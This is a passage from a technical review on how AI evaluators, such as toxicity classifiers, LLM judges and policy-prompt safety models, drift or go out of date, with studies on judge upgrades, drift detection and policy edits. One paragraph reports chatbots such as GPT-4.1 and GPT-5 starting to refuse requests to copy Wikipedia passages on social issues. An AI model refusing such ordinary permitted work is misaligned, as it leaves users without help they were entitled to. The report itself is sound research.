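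Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt barely changed accuracy, so a developer who tells an LLM judge to apply "the norms of 2026" shouldn't assume it will.

Because the questions change too, a benchmark based on the newest wave can use fewer of its questions the further back a comparison goes. Liu and colleagues found 144 suitable opinion questions in wave 7, but only 75 of them also appeared in waves 5 and 6, and only 48 appeared in wave 4 as well.

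### Scores near the ceiling

A moral benchmark can also stop being useful while its labels are still right. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli et al., 2025) notes that models are starting to reach top scores on existing benchmarks of moral values, and that leaked test data may invalidate the results.

Outdated labels do the most damage when models score near the top of a benchmark. If people have changed their view of 30 items in a 1,000-item benchmark, a model that agrees with people today on every item scores 97%, while one that memorised the published answers scores 100%. Those 30 items hardly affect the ranking when most models score 70%, but they can decide it when all the models score above 95%. A developer who picks the top scorer would then be choosing the model that most often gives the outdated answers.

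Keeping the answers secret prevents memorisation but leaves the 30 outdated labels in place. Replacing the items deals with both problems if the new labels are current, which is why self-renewing benchmarks have attracted interest.

### New items and an old scorer

Researchers can renew a benchmark by adding dated texts every year, as in the Reddit experiment, but someone has to keep collecting and labelling the posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues expect collecting them to get harder because access to social media data is limited. Sentence pairs with new words are easier to extend because dictionaries such as Wiktionary keep recording new terms.

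However, new items aren't necessarily typical of current language. Dynabench collects its posts in rounds, and people write the posts in each round to fool the latest models. On the Reddit posts, the RoBERTa versions trained on later rounds scored slightly lower than the version trained on the first round.

Language models can also write the items. Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Compass Benchmarks*, describe a platform that compares 33 models on values such as benevolence and conformity. It generates questions that maximise

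(1 − α) · D + α · I

D measures how much the models' values appear to differ in their answers, I measures how strongly the answers express values, and α sets the balance between the two. The platform repeats this process whenever a developer releases or updates a model. New questions are harder to memorise, and searching for differences between models keeps their scores from clustering together.

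Neither term in the formula refers to what people currently think. The items change in response to changes in the models, so if public opinion moved while the models stayed the same, nothing would prompt new items. This isn't a failure by Yao and colleagues' own standard, since they promise only that the items keep pace with models, but it means the benchmark may not keep pace with society.

The scoring creates a bigger problem. Open-ended answers have no answer key, so a value recogniser, which combines a large language model with a smaller fine-tuned one, identifies the values each answer expresses. It rates each question and answer together, and the model's score is the average of these ratings. Replacing the questions therefore leaves the recogniser unchanged. If it was trained on outdated labels, it will apply the outdated standard to the new questions. It may even be less accurate on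 them than on the old ones, because new questions are more likely to draw out words and situations that were absent from its training data.

The search for differences can then make matters worse, because the generator uses the same recogniser to tell whether models differ. Suppose it has 1,000 possible questions to choose from, and two models really differ on 100 of them. On another 50, one model uses a newer expression that the recogniser misreads, so the models only seem to differ. In a random sample, 5% of the questions would have this fault. But the generator selects questions that show a difference, and if it keeps all 150, a third of the questions in the test will show only false differences.

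The main evidence for the question-generating method is Yao and colleagues' finding that four very different models scored almost the same on a static benchmark but clearly differently on the generated questions. They conclude that the static test had hit a ceiling. It may have, but a process designed to find disagreement will tend to find some even among models with very similar values.

Model-written items don't keep a benchmark current if its scorer is out of date. The items may not be current either, since the four models in Daryani's study responded only weakly to a stated year. Galatolo and colleagues describe another benchmark with changing questions, which has the same weakness because it uses a classifier to decide whether answers are morally acceptable. Tests that rely on Perspective API have it too, and their scores can also change when Google updates the service. The remedy is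 to have people label a sample of answers to each new set of questions and check the scorer against those labels. That brings back much of the labelling cost that automatic generation was supposed to save.

Kierans and colleagues want more tests of whether a model can apply a stated moral theory correctly, for example by deriving a verdict from Kant's principles. The correct answers wouldn't depend on public opinion, so they wouldn't change as norms do. But such tests can't measure whether people would find a model's behaviour acceptable, and the field doesn't yet have a shared set of expert answers for them.

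### When to retire a benchmark

Some benchmarks are beyond repair. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to withdraw one in whole or in part:

- models score near the maximum
- the items have leaked into training data
- the mix of answers is unbalanced, so a model can score well by always giving the common one
- too many labels are wrong
- the task no longer matters
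- the design rests on assumptions that no longer hold
- the meaning of the task or its labels has shifted as language or social conventions changed

The paper sets no thresholds for any of these, but saturation and labelling errors are easy to measure. An audit of MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, found errors in 6.5% of all questions and in 57% of those it checked on virology. A virology expert can confirm such an error, but showing that a moral label has become wrong takes careful relabelling, which hardly anyone has done for the main value benchmarks. This makes the last reason on the list, which is the most relevant to norm change, the hardest to invoke.

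Partial retirement suits value benchmarks best because judgments about extramarital affairs and the death penalty, for example, go out of date at different speeds. The owner can withdraw leaked items, correct outdated labels and leave the rest alone. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend numbering each version, publishing the reasons for changes, explaining how to read older scores and allowing appeals. They note that replacing a test takes less work than replacing training data, because developers only need to run the new test on their existing models.

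The larger obstacle is that few people gain from retiring a benchmark. AI companies lose scores they have advertised and the ability to compare new models with old ones. The benchmark's creators lose some standing, and other creators have already stopped maintaining their benchmarks. San Joaquin and colleagues therefore propose letting outside bodies, such as the European Union's AI Office, publish lists of benchmarks that developers should no longer use.

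## What happens when the scoring model is retrained or replaced

Even if a benchmark's questions and labels are current, its scores stop being comparable if the owner of the scoring model retrains it, replaces it or shuts it down. The best-documented case is Perspective API, which its owner has repeatedly retrained since 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026.

### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, offered Perspective free to publishers and researchers. A user sends in a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably make people leave a discussion. Perspective also gives separate scores for threats, insults, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day.

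Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Eighteen are critiques, and the table shows what the other 223 used it for.

| Use | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Testing Perspective itself as a detector of abuse | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |

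In the last three groups, 140 papers in all, Perspective was the measuring instrument, so a change in Perspective could change the finding.

The scores were hard to interpret even when the model stayed the same. Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but its labelling instructions let raters apply the label for either reason alone. Jigsaw also normalised the scores on a data set that was half toxic, unlike any real comment section. The service read only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. Researchers then used their own thresholds, often unreported, to turn the scores into yes-or-no labels.

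Jigsaw had good reason to retrain the model, since slurs and coded language keep changing. But it published no version numbers or list of changes. It announced some updates in an online group, where it warned that it couldn't announce them all. Anyone comparing a score from 2019 with one from 2022 therefore couldn't look up whether the same model had produced both.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. To preserve some record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. Researchers will be able to compare a new classifier with Perspective only on those texts, and the archive can't recover the versions that produced older results. Their paper also sets out ten requirements for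 a successor, half of them about governance.

### The same text, rescored

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how the updates had affected published results. The team started with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give a language model the prompts and use Perspective to score what it writes next. The published scores for the sentences dated from before September 2020, and the team rescored them in February 2023. A score above 0.5 counted as toxic.

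| | Published scores | Scores in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

Roughly 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The paper gives the net fall in toxic prompts as 49%, although its own counts work out at 46%. The whole change came from the model. Nobody had asked people about the prompts again, so we can't tell whether the newer scores are closer to people's judgments than the old ones. A researcher who saw only the two totals might wrongly conclude that society had become more tolerant of rude language.

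The updates also changed how language models ranked against each other. HELM, a widely used benchmark, had scored each model's output only once, when it added the model, so its toxicity ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved output of all 37 models in April 2023, the main measure, the share of outputs that count as toxic, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 31st to 34th although its share stayed at 10.1%.

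HELM was about six months old at the time. The least toxic models hardly moved in the ranking, so a developer looking for the safest one would probably have made the same choice. The changes mattered more to anyone comparing models in the middle and lower part of the table, where many models have similar scores.

Papers on reducing toxicity had a similar problem, because they often copied rival methods' published scores instead of rescoring the text. One method, UDDIA, had a worst-case toxicity score of 33.2% in its developers' late 2022 paper. A few months later, the same text scored 23.6%. If a new method is scored with the more lenient scorer and compared with its rivals' old scores, it will look better than it is.

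Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark owners to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the owner should rescore every earlier model too. Rescoring requires the models' saved outputs and a working scoring service, so it will no longer be possible with Perspective from January 2027.

### One tool at both ends

Some errors stay hidden even if the scoring model never changes. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to remove toxic text from training data, and researchers then used Perspective to grade the kind of models trained on such data.

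Suppose a collection of training text contains 100 hateful posts. Sixty use slurs that the scoring tool recognises, and 40 express the same contempt politely and get low scores. Filtering with the tool removes the 60, so a model trained on the remaining text learns hate only from the 40. If that model later writes in the same polite style, the tool will miss it and the model will appear clean.

Perspective also flags harmless text too often when it is in African-American English or contains reclaimed slurs. Filtering removes much of that text, so the model learns less about how those communities speak. This loss is just as hard to detect, because the final toxicity test only scores what the model writes.

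Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar loop in research on classifiers. Researchers trained classifiers using Perspective's scores as labels, then tested them by how well they agreed with Perspective. A classifier would score higher on such a test by copying Perspective's mistakes than by correcting them.

The same loop can hide an outdated norm. The remedy is to have people do the grading, or a tool with a separate set of labels. How much error the loop has added in practice is unknown, because Hartmann and colleagues reviewed papers and did not measure the effect.

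### Judges that belong to someone else

When a team uses an LLM judge through a provider's service, the provider can change the model behind it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI can do this with its free moderation service, which runs under the single name "omni-moderation-latest".

Retraining or replacing a model can change its social judgments. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth still had its old name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of such changes. These models were making investment decisions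 rather than grading other systems, but a scoring model from the same providers is subject to the same terms.

A model's behaviour on topics that matter to value evaluators can also change without any announcement. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked chatbots to copy out Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing some on medication abortion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

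For this reason, *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends checking LLM judges repeatedly instead of validating them once. A team can avoid unexpected changes by running an open-weight judge on its own computers, where nobody else can alter it. But the team will eventually want a better judge, and then it needs to know what the replacement will change.

### Three ways a new judge can differ

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, treat a judge as a function that turns an item x into a score:

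s(x) = g(w·z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the item on several criteria, w is the weight on each criterion, and b is a constant that raises or lowers every total. The function g converts the total into a score on the judge's scale. A new version can change b, w or g, and each change calls for a different response.

If only b changes, the judge becomes stricter or more lenient by the same amount on every item. Zhang and Yang call this a change of **origin**. The items stay in the same order, so the team can **calibrate** by scoring some items with both judges and working out a conversion between the two scales.

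If w changes, the **order** of some items changes. Suppose a judge rates comments for swearing and contempt, each from 0 to 10. Comment A is friendly but full of swearing, and comment B is polite but demeaning.

| | Swearing | Contempt | Old judge (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | New judge (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment A | 8 | 1 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| Comment B | 1 | 7 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

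The old judge rates comment A worse than comment B, but the new judge rates B worse. No conversion of the old scores can fix this, because the new judge may give different scores to two comments that the old judge scored the same. The team has to rescore the old items with the new judge or keep the old judge.

If g flattens, the judge loses **resolution**, meaning it gives nearly everything the same score. Calibration can't restore the differences because the scores no longer contain them. The team should withhold the new judge or find a prompt with which it works.

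To see which of these happen in practice, Zhang and Yang tested upgrades of three open-weight models. Old and new versions scored the same research proposals, which came from submissions to machine-learning conferences. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness and identified their flaws. The table shows the results for the main pool of proposals, with shifts measured in standard deviations (SD).

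| Upgrade | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% replaced | Extra turnover due to the new version | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points | Origin |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter, possibly zero | 39% | 35 points | Order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points | Resolution |

The fourth column allows for the fact that running the same version twice also changes the selection somewhat.

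Mistral 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its top 30% depended mostly on how the researchers broke ties. Choosing 30% at random would have replaced about 70% of the proposals in the old judge's top 30%. Mistral 3.2 still wrote explanations specific to each proposal, and its lists of defects still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones, so someone who checked it by reading its comments would have found nothing wrong. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores, and the same upgrade caused no collapse when the items were code reviews.

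Gemma's average score hardly changed, but after accounting for ordinary variation, its upgrade changed the selection of proposals more than either of the other upgrades did. The new version scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 SD lower and the strongest third 0.43 SD higher. These shifts largely cancelled out in the average, so a team that compared only averages would have approved this upgrade first.

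Qwen comes closest to having all its scores shift by the same amount, but its rankings also changed by more than chance would explain. A linear conversion could correct much of the change in its average score, but would account for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. That might be good enough for reporting how much abuse a platform hosts, but not for deciding which posts to remove.

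Newer judges aren't necessarily stricter. Two of the three upgrades made the judge more lenient, while OpenAI's move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 made it stricter by 0.73 SD. The gap between versions doesn't seem to exist simply because the newer one knows more, since it barely narrowed when Zhang and Yang gave both versions the same facts about each proposal.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls before any replacement, using items of known quality. The team first checks whether more than half the scores fall on one value, or whether the judge has stopped separating good items from bad. It then checks whether the two versions' rankings differ by more than repeated runs of either version do. If neither problem appears, it checks how many items have crossed the pass mark, and calibrates if more than 10% have. Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so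 the thresholds still need testing elsewhere. A small sample can also understate how many items cross the pass mark. For the GPT upgrade, 12.5% crossed in the sample, compared with 33% in the full pool. Calibration reduced the full-pool figure to 19%.

Checking only the new judge's accuracy doesn't replace this test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in how often they matched human preferences. But two judges that each match people 80% of the time could disagree on up to 40% of items. Letting a judge vote several times doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its errors. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

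### Tests on safety and moral judgments

Research proposals are very different from insults and moral dilemmas, and no published study seems to repeat Zhang and Yang's design with safety or value judgments, though a few come close.

*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) compares five judges that used the same prompt to rate 330 responses for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 3.17 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 3.58 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had almost identical averages, but Gemma's results show that judges with matching averages can still disagree about individual responses.

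Changing the scoring model's prompt can matter more than changing the model itself. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the responses using 12 prompts that shared the same definition of harm. It classed 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful with one prompt and 37.5% with another. Even prompts that differed only in surface wording produced gaps of up to 20 percentage points. The safest and least safe models kept their rankings, but some in the middle switched places.

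The study also tried other judges. In a rough comparison of GLM-5, MiniMax M2 and Sonnet, Sonnet was the strictest when the prompts were the same. With GLM-5's prompts, Sonnet classed an average of 17.0% of responses as harmful, compared with 14.2% for GLM-5. With MiniMax's prompts, Sonnet averaged 11.6% and MiniMax 8.6%. Sonnet also had a lower average of 7.9%, but that came from a different set of prompts and can't be compared directly with the other judges' averages. The gaps of about three points are much smaller than the one that wording produced for DeepSeek, though an average over six models may hide larger differences.

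Results for harassment, the HarmBench category closest to everyday offence, didn't vary between prompts. We can learn little from this, because Sonnet found no harmful response in that category with any prompt, and there were no borderline cases on which the prompts could disagree. Zhang also had no human labels, so we can't tell from the study which prompt gives the right answer.

The form of the answer also affects how models judge moral questions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put 20 dilemmas to ten models in many equivalent forms. A consistent model that answers "no" to "Do you approve?" should answer "yes" to "Do you oppose?" With extended reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often answered "no" to both. On a scale from −1 (strongest pull towards "no") to +1 (strongest pull towards "yes"), it scored −0.91. Two configurations of its successor, Sonnet 5,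 scored +0.07 and +0.12.

Huang's results have a clear implication for upgrades, although Huang wasn't studying them. A team that asked its judge only "Is this acceptable?" might see far more approvals after moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5, even if the two models' moral views were the same. Asking the question both ways would expose much of the difference. Huang also had models state their decisions freely and used a second model to record them. Two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both classified.

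### When the judge stays the same

If a team freezes its judge permanently to avoid these problems, the judge may do worse as the systems it scores keep changing, because it was trained on older models' answers.

Singh, Xu and colleagues tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), using competition mathematics and knowledge questions from 14 fields. They gave each judge a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model and asked it to pick the better one. They trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models such as Gemma 2 and others on answers from newer, stronger models such as Gemma 3, using three base models and three training methods.

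On the mathematics questions, every judge trained on the older answers was less accurate on the newer ones, and judges trained on the newer answers mostly did worse on the older ones. Familiarity with a model's style of answer must therefore matter, though the newer answers may also be harder to judge because a strong model's mistakes may be subtler. Training on the newer answers raised accuracy on them in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points.

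The retrained judges were nearly as accurate on older answers as the judges they replaced, and some were better. Continuing to train an old judge on new answers usually worked about as well as starting again. But nearly all the judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training, so a judge may need retraining when its benchmark gets new questions.

None of this involved values. Singh and colleagues worked on mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key, so they could label any number of new answers automatically. A team retraining a judge of offence or harm would need people to label them. Two versions with similar accuracy on old answers can also give different verdicts, so the comparison between versions is still necessary.

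### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

When a chatbot's safety score falls, the chatbot may have become worse, or the provider may have changed the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two using an anchor set, a collection of items whose human labels never change.

1. **Label the anchors.** People label a set of items before monitoring begins. Li's main configuration used 200.
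2. **Rescore them regularly.** For every five new items from the system, the current judge also scores one anchor, drawn at random.
3. **Measure the gap.** For each anchor, the team compares the judge's score with the human label, then compares that gap with the judge's average gap at the start.
4. **Run a continuous test.** The test adds up the evidence that the gap has changed, and sounds an alarm when there is enough.
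5. **Decide what to blame.** A separate test watches the system's own scores for a fall, and a rule combines the two alarms.

Because the anchors and their labels are fixed, changes in the chatbot can't affect the judge's scores on them. Apart from random variation, only a change in the judge can change those scores.

The continuous test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and, before each anchor, stakes some of it on the judge having become more lenient. The money after n anchors is

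M = Π (1 + λ · (g − q))

where g is the gap on the latest anchor, q is the average gap at the start (both rescaled to run from 0 to 1), and λ is the size of the bet. The sign of g − q is reversed for a bet that the judge has become stricter. If the judge hasn't changed, every bet is fair, and the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. One of Li's data sets has five quality ratings, which makes ten bets in all, so an alarm at 100 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 10%. This holds however long the monitoring runs and whenever the team decides to look.

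For example, suppose q is 0.50 and a more lenient judge raises the typical g to 0.55. With λ = 1, each anchor multiplies the money by about 1.05, so it passes 100 after about 95 anchors, or 475 new items. Real scores vary from one anchor to the next, which would slow the growth.

The usual practice is to apply a 5% significance test to a rolling window of recent scores after every new observation, with no correction for the number of tests. In Li's simulations, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the anchor method.

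A stricter judge also lowers the system's scores, so it may set off the system alarm before the anchor alarm. The rule must therefore attribute the change to the judge if the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the system alarm. It attributes the change to the system only if the system alarm goes off and the anchor alarm does not go off within that window.

Li tested the method on human ratings of chatbot answers, using two real changes of judge.

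| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A newer, more lenient Gemini model replaced the judge | Detected in 60 of 60 runs |
| The same judge received a stricter prompt | Blamed on the judge in 110 of 120 runs, with a window of 300 items |

The 60 detections are weaker evidence for the blame rule because the system alarm responds only to falling scores, so a more lenient judge could hardly have set it off. The stricter prompt is a better test, and there the rule wrongly blamed the system in the remaining ten runs. In half of the 120 runs the system had also become worse at the same time, but the rule still counts "judge" as the right answer because nobody can trust the system's scores until the judge is fixed. A team that gets this verdict should therefore check the system again after fixing the judge.

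On a second data set, of summaries, the method detected the lenient judge in only 50 of 60 runs but never attributed the stricter prompt's effect to the system. The number of anchors matters a lot. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, the method detected the lenient judge in only 7% of runs on either data set. The full version cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score everything.

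The test also measures only the average gap, so it detects changes of origin well but may miss the other two kinds. If a new judge became stricter about contempt and more lenient about swearing, as in the example of the two comments, the shifts could cancel out across the anchors. A team could catch this by also comparing how the old and new judges rank the anchors, as Zhang and Yang do.

A more basic limit is that frozen labels can help detect changes in the judge but not in society. If people's views shift and the judge stays the same, the anchor alarm won't go off, just as an outdated classifier keeps its score on a frozen test. Retraining the judge to follow the new views may then set off the alarm. Li acknowledges the problem and recommends having people relabel the anchors from time to time.

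## How to update an evaluator and keep scores comparable

A team can update an outdated evaluator by retraining the model, rewriting the policy prompt, using software to search for a better judge prompt, or giving recent judgments more weight than old ones. Any of these changes can make new scores impossible to compare with old ones.

| Method | What goes in | Main cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
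| Retraining | New human labels | Thousands of labels | Nobody can read the new rule from the weights |
| Rewriting the policy prompt | An edited document | More computing for every item | The model may not follow the edit |
| Re-optimising the judge's prompt | Recent human ratings | Ratings and many model calls | The prompt can become too specialised |
| Weighting recent judgments | Dated labels | A steady supply of labels | Short-lived shifts count heavily |

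### Retraining on new labels

A toxicity classifier learns its standard only from labels, so any policy change requires retraining it, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes. The team first has to relabel enough of the examples that the change affects. Suppose the training data contain 600 jokes about disability and the team relabels only 100. The other 500 still have their old labels, which will probably outweigh the new ones.

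The effort can improve accuracy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from a written policy. *BARRED* (2026) makes a similar point and proposes synthetic training examples as a cheaper source of data. Synthetic examples suit a rule that is already written down, but they can't reveal a shift in public opinion because no member of the public has judged them.

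A team can also correct a classifier without retraining it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this with small added models, called probes, that use the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to conflict with a written policy. The method brought three classifiers closer to the policy on both data sets tested, but agreement with human annotators improved in only four of the six combinations of classifier and data set. The probes need access to the classifier's internals, which most commercial services don't provide.

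### Rewriting the policy prompt

A policy-prompt classifier takes the rules and the text together as input, so an edit to the rules applies to the next item it classifies. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, in two sizes that anyone can download. It writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict, which takes much more computing than an ordinary classifier. OpenAI therefore uses smaller models to select which content its internal version, Safety Reasoner, examines. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of all computing in some of OpenAI's launches.

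Older guard models depend more on the categories they learned in training. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that Meta trained and tested the first Llama Guard on a list of six categories, and a later version on a longer list from an industry standard. Google's ShieldGemma does read a policy in its prompt, although OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls both it and Llama Guard "prebaked". *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) also lists the newer Llama Guard 4 as adjustable by prompt.

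Several newer models learn from many policies instead of one. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduces a model and a set of 40,000 custom policies. Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their nine-billion-parameter model on contradictory examples so it would have to interpret the given policy instead of memorising one. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model with more than 80 built-in types of risk, which an operator can narrow, expand or replace. Its training data include counterfactual labels, which give the verdict a text would receive under a different policy.

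### Whether the model follows the new rule

Judges respond to a change of policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small commercial models judge the same records of AI agents at work, first under a strict safety policy and then under a lenient one. Depending on the model, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe.

The number of verdicts a model changes is harder to control. By design, strict and lenient human labels differed on about half of the items in the sample. If the items in this test kept that balance, the model that changed 71% of its verdicts changed too many, and the one that changed 32% changed too few. However, the human labellers' two standards may not match the two policies exactly.

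Rewording a policy without changing its meaning altered up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes from rerunning the same prompt. In three of the four models, moving the exceptions to a separate section altered the most verdicts. Weng and colleagues' figures show that judges react much more strongly to meaningful edits than to meaningless ones, although they describe the two reactions as about equal. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra changes from rewording.

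Changing one specific rule is a harder test than making a whole policy more lenient. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the right verdict became "safe". The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained for this kind of work, did so only 36% of the time. Its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74% when the researchers shuffled the rules.

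Editing a policy can raise an evaluator's score without teaching the model the distinction the edit describes. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) gives an example using 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, which members of the targeted communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. Adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation raised the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64.

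However, the estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, by 0.13 on average for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so calling every post reclaimed would give an F1 of 0.74 (2 × 0.59 / 1.59), and the amended policy still scored lower than that. Chance and Chang couldn't steer Llama Guard 3 at all, and clearer definitions made two general-purpose models less accurate.

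The models' explanations are poor evidence that the models have followed an edit. After the researchers added definitions to the prompt, the models used the new vocabulary to justify opposite verdicts. For example, "reclamatory" became one of the most distinctive terms in explanations of why a slur was *derogatory*.

Models have particular trouble with rules that contradict their training. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 language models with four sets of rules for settings such as esports chat and shopping reviews. Each set banned a short list of behaviours and allowed everything else. The models struggled to update their verdicts when a rule became permissive, especially if it allowed something they had learned to treat as harmful. If this holds for value evaluators in general, they will adapt more easily when norms become stricter than when norms relax. Weng's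 judges readily followed lenient policies, but those policies changed the general threshold for a violation, which may conflict less with training than allowing a particular insult does.

Reversing a criterion works even less well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a language model to rewrite the marking criterion for 1,000 health conversations so that it meant the opposite. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers from a Llama model.

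A judge can also treat two different rules as one. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) compared a rule against harmful intent with a rule against usable instructions. Asking how to get away with murder breaks the first rule but not the second, yet Llama 3.1 marked the question unsafe under both. On real chatbot conversations where the two rules required different verdicts, four models gave both correct verdicts 6% to 17% of the time. The correct verdicts came from another model's ratings, but a panel of five people mostly agreed with them on a sample. A platform that narrowed its policy from harmful intent to usable instructions might therefore see little change in what its judge flags.

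Long policies add another difficulty. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list every rule a conversation had broken. The table shows how often the list was exactly right, first with separate rules, then with exceptions and conditions, and finally with the policy rewritten in invented terms.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
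| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact match is a strict test because one mistake fails the whole case, and the policies averaged 16, 29 and 33 rules at the three levels. If mistakes on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5 would have judged about 96%, 96% and 94% of individual rules correctly. The smaller model handled exceptions much better when it checked one rule at a time, but this requires a separate call for each rule.

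These results suggest a test for any edited policy. The team chooses some items whose verdict the edit should change and some similar items whose verdict should stay the same. For the amendment on slurs, these would be reclaimed and derogatory uses of the same words. The team then runs the old policy twice, the new policy, and a reworded version of it. A good edit changes the verdicts on the first group but not the second, and rewording it changes verdicts no more than running the same prompt again does. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses similar pairs for images, with two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same picture.

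### Re-optimising a judge's prompt

A team can have software try many versions of an evaluator's prompt and keep the one that best matches recent human ratings, instead of editing the prompt by hand. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) examines when to do this for an evaluator whose cases are changing.

The researchers used German and English conversations between customers and shopping chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. An AI judge scored 500 chatbot turns in order. After turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, the software used the ratings so far to look for a better prompt for the judge. One of the simpler methods had a stronger model write 12 new scoring rubrics, tested them against the current one, and kept the best.

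In the main experiment, the mix of high and low human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. The table compares the average error of one version of the rubric method with that of the unchanged original prompt. The judge was GPT-5.4-nano, and the streams were ones where the ratings were low at first.

| Turns | Average error | Compared with the original prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 164–214, before the change | 0.37 | 58% lower |
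| 215–265, just after it | 0.66 | 12% higher |
| 266–417, after one update | 0.69 | 11% lower |
| 418–500, after two updates | 0.52 | 25% lower |

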